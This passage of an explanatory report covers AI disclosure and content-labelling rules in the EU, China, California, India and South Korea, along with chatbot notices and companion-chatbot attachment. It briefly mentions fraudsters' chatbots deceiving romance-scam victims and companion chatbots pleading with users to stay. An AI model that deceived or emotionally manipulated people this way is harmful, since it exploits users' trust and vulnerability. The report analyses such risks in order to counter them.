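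There is little direct evidence on how long people remember such notices, but few people remembered the text beside the AdChoices icon. A company should therefore include "AI" in the chatbot's name, for example "Ada, AI assistant", so that the disclosure stays visible throughout the chat. The company should also repeat the notice before advice about health or money, and when a user asks for a human or seems to think they are talking to one. In a voice chat, the software has to speak the notice aloud.

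Reminders based on time alone are easy to miss. Some American laws require a reminder every three hours, but a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes, nine times a day, would never see one if the clock restarts with each session. The company should count total use across sessions.

A company can test whether the notice works by asking users, after a 20-minute chat, who answered them. The dangerous mistake would be for someone who had talked to a chatbot to say "someone in customer service." The test should also cover people who joined halfway through and people who were transferred from a chatbot to a human, since many support services now use both.

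In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written responses made people feel more heard than human ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned that the response came from AI. Together with the sales calls, this suggests that notices reduce trust even when the service is good. That loss may be worth accepting for the sake of honesty, but it gives companies a reason to make the notice small. An auditor should therefore check the size and timing of a notice as well as whether it exists.

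Attachment is harder to prevent, because people can become attached to something they know is a machine. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues analysed posts by users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet, and some were distressed when it behaved badly. The app openly offered an AI companion, so a lack of disclosure was not the problem.

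A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and the researchers did not test notices. But all the participants knew they were talking to AI, and some still became dependent on it.

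Most companion users therefore learn nothing new from a reminder that says only "I am an AI." It could even hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to, particularly if it appears just after they confide something painful. Designers can test other measures against it, such as suggesting a break after long use, preventing the chatbot from pleading with users to stay, and helping users contact a friend or a crisis line.

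Someone who falls in love with a fraudster's chatbot on a dating site needs a different kind of help. No one has told her she is talking to an AI, and she may have no reason to want to be told. UK Finance found that victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each, so her bank has several chances to notice the pattern. A bank employee who calls after the second payment should begin by asking whether she has ever met the man and what he says the money is for, rather than arguing about whether he is an AI.

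## Checking the design against the law

Disclosure laws do little to stop a fraudster's chatbot because they mainly work on companies willing to comply. A designer should check whom each rule binds and who can read the signal it requires, since a lawful design can still show recipients nothing.

### The EU duties and their readers

Article 50(1) of the AI Act serves recipients directly by requiring providers to design chatbots and voice assistants so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first conversation, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which also contain the deepfake criteria, extend this to AI agents that contact other people. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a clinic's AI assistant phoned Ruth,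 she would also learn which clinic to call back.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that software can detect it, and to make a detector available. The Act says people must get the information by the time of first exposure, which the European Commission interprets here as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. A recipient who never doubts a picture therefore doesn't benefit from this duty unless a platform turns the mark into a label.

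The law makes a sensible exception for assistive technology. If Anna lost her voice and spoke through a clone of it, the provider would not have to mark her speech, because the words would still be hers.

Article 50(4) also puts the recipient first by requiring deployers who publish a deepfake to disclose it in a way that people can perceive without special tools. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include checking the facts, so a quick spell-check does not count. If a newspaper uses AI to substantially rewrite an article after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

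Platforms have no duty under Article 50 when they only carry other people's content. The main EU law for them is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Under Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA, one way to reduce these risks is to put "prominent markings" on deceptive pictures, audio and video, whether or not AI made them.

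### Dates, fines and the code's status

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, but the extension did not cover chatbot notices or deepfake disclosures. The amending regulation that granted the extension appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The September upload tests therefore took place while many tools were still allowed to leave files unmarked. An auditor who repeats them now can treat a missing mark as a possible breach.

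Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before August, but old AI-written text does need a label if someone publishes it for the first time now.

The code of practice is voluntary. Reed Smith reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. Companies that sign can use its measures to demonstrate compliance, and regulators will focus on whether they follow those measures. DLA Piper points out that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that do not sign have to prove that their own methods are good enough, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually.

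By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. The half on marking had 103 signatories and the half on labelling had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the half on marking. TikTok, X, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney and Luma were not on either list. These six still have to obey the law, but an auditor cannot hold them to the code's more specific promises.

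Signing the code does not commit a platform's owner to labelling what users post. Meta, for example, has committed to marking what its own AI tools produce, but the code only encourages it to preserve other companies' metadata on Facebook and Instagram.

The code calls for two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on pictures, video, audio and documents such as PDFs. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. One layer is also enough for a closed product such as a car's navigation system, if its output cannot easily leave the device. In other cases, a provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as both layers together.

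The code by Bontcheva and colleagues also requires that newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers get free use of the detector, without a limit on the number of requests. Where technically feasible, the result has to show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or an AI detector. An investigator can also download the result as a signed record with the time and a hash of the file, which could help if someone later disputes what she checked.

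The next deadline is 2 February 2027, when signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard method that sends a file to the right company's detector, build a shared detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or choose another method that works comparably well. With a signpost, people wouldn't have to guess which company's detector to try.

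A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. National authorities enforce most of the rules, but the EU's AI Office handles systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Anyone can file a complaint.

As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50. The lack of fines is weak evidence about compliance, because the main duties have applied for only four months and the extension for existing generators ended days ago.

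### The private person who posts a deepfake

The biggest gap for recipients is the AI Act's exemption for individuals who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. If Ian Weber posted the Maduro picture as a private person, Article 50 would not currently require him to disclose it, even if millions of people in the EU saw it.

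The draft guidelines from May 2026 were stricter. heise online's *AI Transparency* reported that people who shared private creations on social platforms would have to label any that could influence political opinion. Mondaq reported that the exemption would not cover deepfakes made available to the public. The final version drops this restriction.

The exemption is defensible because regulators cannot investigate millions of individuals, and a heavy fine for a careless joke would be unfair. But a political fake aimed at strangers is hardly "purely personal" in the ordinary sense. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a similar exemption in data protection law did not cover publishing information about people on the open internet. The guidelines are not binding, so the court could also interpret the AI Act more strictly than they do.

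The exemption doesn't cover anyone who regularly earns money from an activity, because they are acting professionally. An influencer who lives on advertising income therefore has to disclose deepfakes, even from outside the EU if they can foresee that people in the EU will see the post. The generator's provider also has to mark the output, no matter who uses the generator.

Even that last protection can fail with downloadable models. The AI Act covers complete open-source AI systems, but Article 50 does not directly cover a model published on its own. Someone who runs such a model at home for private purposes may be able to post a realistic fake that nobody was required to mark or disclose.

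Platforms have to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against systemic risks. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 35(1)(k) makes labels one option for doing this, not a direct obligation. But the European Commission's 2024 advice on elections recommends labelling deepfakes and keeping the labels when people reshare the posts. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed an EU code on disinformation that commits them to policies against deceptive uses of AI, including warnings to users.

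This is much harder to enforce than a flat rule because one unlabelled deepfake is not in itself a breach. A regulator would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate, while the platform could point to the fakes it had removed or made less visible. Slaughter and May add that it is unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it widely.

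A duty to label every deepfake would also cause trouble, because platforms would have to rely on AI detectors for unmarked files, and nervous companies would probably label many real photographs. It would be better to require a label only when a platform finds a valid mark showing that AI generated the content. Platforms failed to label 18 marked uploads in the September test, so even this narrower rule would make a difference.

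National law closes part of the gap. According to DLA Piper, it is a crime in France to spread AI-made images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless it is obvious or disclosed that AI made them. That law could apply to a fake picture of Maduro, but not to an invented missile strike on an anonymous apartment block.

### China, California, India and South Korea

China regulates almost everyone who handles AI-generated content. Its labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, distinguish "explicit" labels that people can perceive from "implicit" ones in the file's metadata. AI services have to add implicit labels to the files they generate, and explicit ones to content that could confuse the public. People who post AI content must declare it, and China has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for private users.

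Chinese platforms must check uploads and choose among three levels of certainty. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform's label says so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the label says the content *may* be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as *suspected* AI. This is more honest than using the same words for a valid mark and a detector's guess, although people may not notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

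The same system lets the state trace content in detail, because the metadata must identify the service that made the file and platforms add information about themselves. A designer can adopt the three levels without the tracing.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment, AB 853, postponed it from January. It covers pictures, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content, let users add a visible one, and run a free detector. For now, recipients therefore see a label only if the person who made the content chose to add one.

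From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a recognised technical standard, tell users when it is there, and let them inspect it. Platforms also must not knowingly strip it. This comes close to the narrower duty proposed above. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must let users include a signed record of where a picture came from, which may help people prove that a photograph is real.

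India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. A service that lets people generate realistic audio or video must label it prominently and add permanent metadata or a similar mark, as far as technically feasible. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a label. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that figure.

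South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies mainly to companies that offer AI services. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and they must label its output. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary output if the company also tells the user about it, but realistic fakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. The act does not require people who only use a generator and post the result to label it, nor platforms that only carry the post.

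| Rule | Who must act | Which signal | Who can read it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and agents | A notice that people are dealing with AI | Recipients | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generators | A machine-readable mark and a detector for it | Platforms, investigators and recipients who check | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
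| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional deployers | A visible or audible disclosure | Recipients | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms and search engines | Prominent markings, as one option | Recipients | Up to 6% of turnover if the measures against systemic risk are inadequate |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Explicit labels and implicit metadata | Recipients see the labels; platforms and investigators read the metadata | Set by other Chinese laws |
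| California's AI Transparency Act | Large generators now, platforms from 2027, device makers from 2028 | Hidden disclosures, optional visible ones and a display of provenance data | Mostly people with a detector until 2027, then also platform users | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| India's amended IT rules | AI services, large platforms and their users | A prominent label and permanent metadata | Recipients see the label; platforms and investigators read the metadata | A platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts |
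| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI services | Advance notice and a label on the output | Users of the service, and recipients if the output is realistic | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |

A single year-long breach would carry a penalty of about $1.8 million in California, while South Korea's maximum is only about $20,000. India's penalty may be the most worrying for a large company, because a platform that loses its legal protection could be liable for what its users post.

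### One design under every rule

Suppose a company runs a popular image generator and a very large social platform. The generator puts an invisible watermark in every picture, and the platform reads the watermark and shows "AI-generated" on the post. A travel agent uses the generator to make a realistic picture of a hotel beach, with whiter sand than the real beach has, and posts it on the platform.

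In the EU, the watermark provides only one of the code's two layers. The company should add signed metadata and a free public detector, or be ready to prove that the watermark is enough on its own. The travel agent is a deployer, and the picture is probably a deepfake because it makes the hotel look better than it is. She can make her disclosure on the platform with its labelling tool, but she shouldn't rely on the automatic label appearing. If she also puts the picture on her website, she has to label it there too.

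The platform's label is the kind of measure that Article 35(1)(k) describes, provided it is prominent and not hidden in the post's description.

The design does not meet China's rules for AI generators, which encourage watermarks but require metadata, plus a visible label on realistic pictures. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for adding one, and the company running the generator must then keep a record for at least six months. The platform must read the metadata and give the travel agent a way to declare that she used AI.

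In California, the watermark could count as the hidden disclosure if it contains, or links to, the company's name, the generator's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must still offer a visible label and a detector. From January 2027, the platform's simple "AI-generated" label will not be enough, because users must be able to inspect the provenance data. The duty on other platforms might also not cover a private watermark that follows no recognised standard, which is another reason to add signed metadata.

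In India, the company would have to add a prominent label when the picture is generated and ask the travel agent for a declaration when she uploads it. In South Korea, the watermark is not enough for a picture this realistic. The platform's label helps people who see the post there, but a downloaded copy would have no disclosure that viewers could recognise.

The company therefore needs to add signed metadata, a visible label inside realistic pictures, a free detector and a question at upload. The better default is to put the visible label on realistic pictures everywhere, not only where the law requires it, because a picture made in Paris can reach a phone in Delhi within minutes, and people in Paris can be deceived too. Users should be able to remove the label only after they confirm that they will disclose the AI use themselves.

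Suppose a private person makes a picture of a missile strike with the same generator, removes the watermark and posts it to cause panic. In the EU, California and South Korea, these disclosure rules do not require the person to declare anything, and the platform has no mark to read. China and India require a declaration, but the forger will lie. The platform can then rely only on its detector, though recipients would at least learn from China's "suspected" label that the platform is unsure.

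That label conflicts with the earlier advice to have a person review such a picture before any public warning. In China the platform may have to display the label before that review, so it should review the most urgent cases first and quickly remove the label from any picture that turns out to be real.
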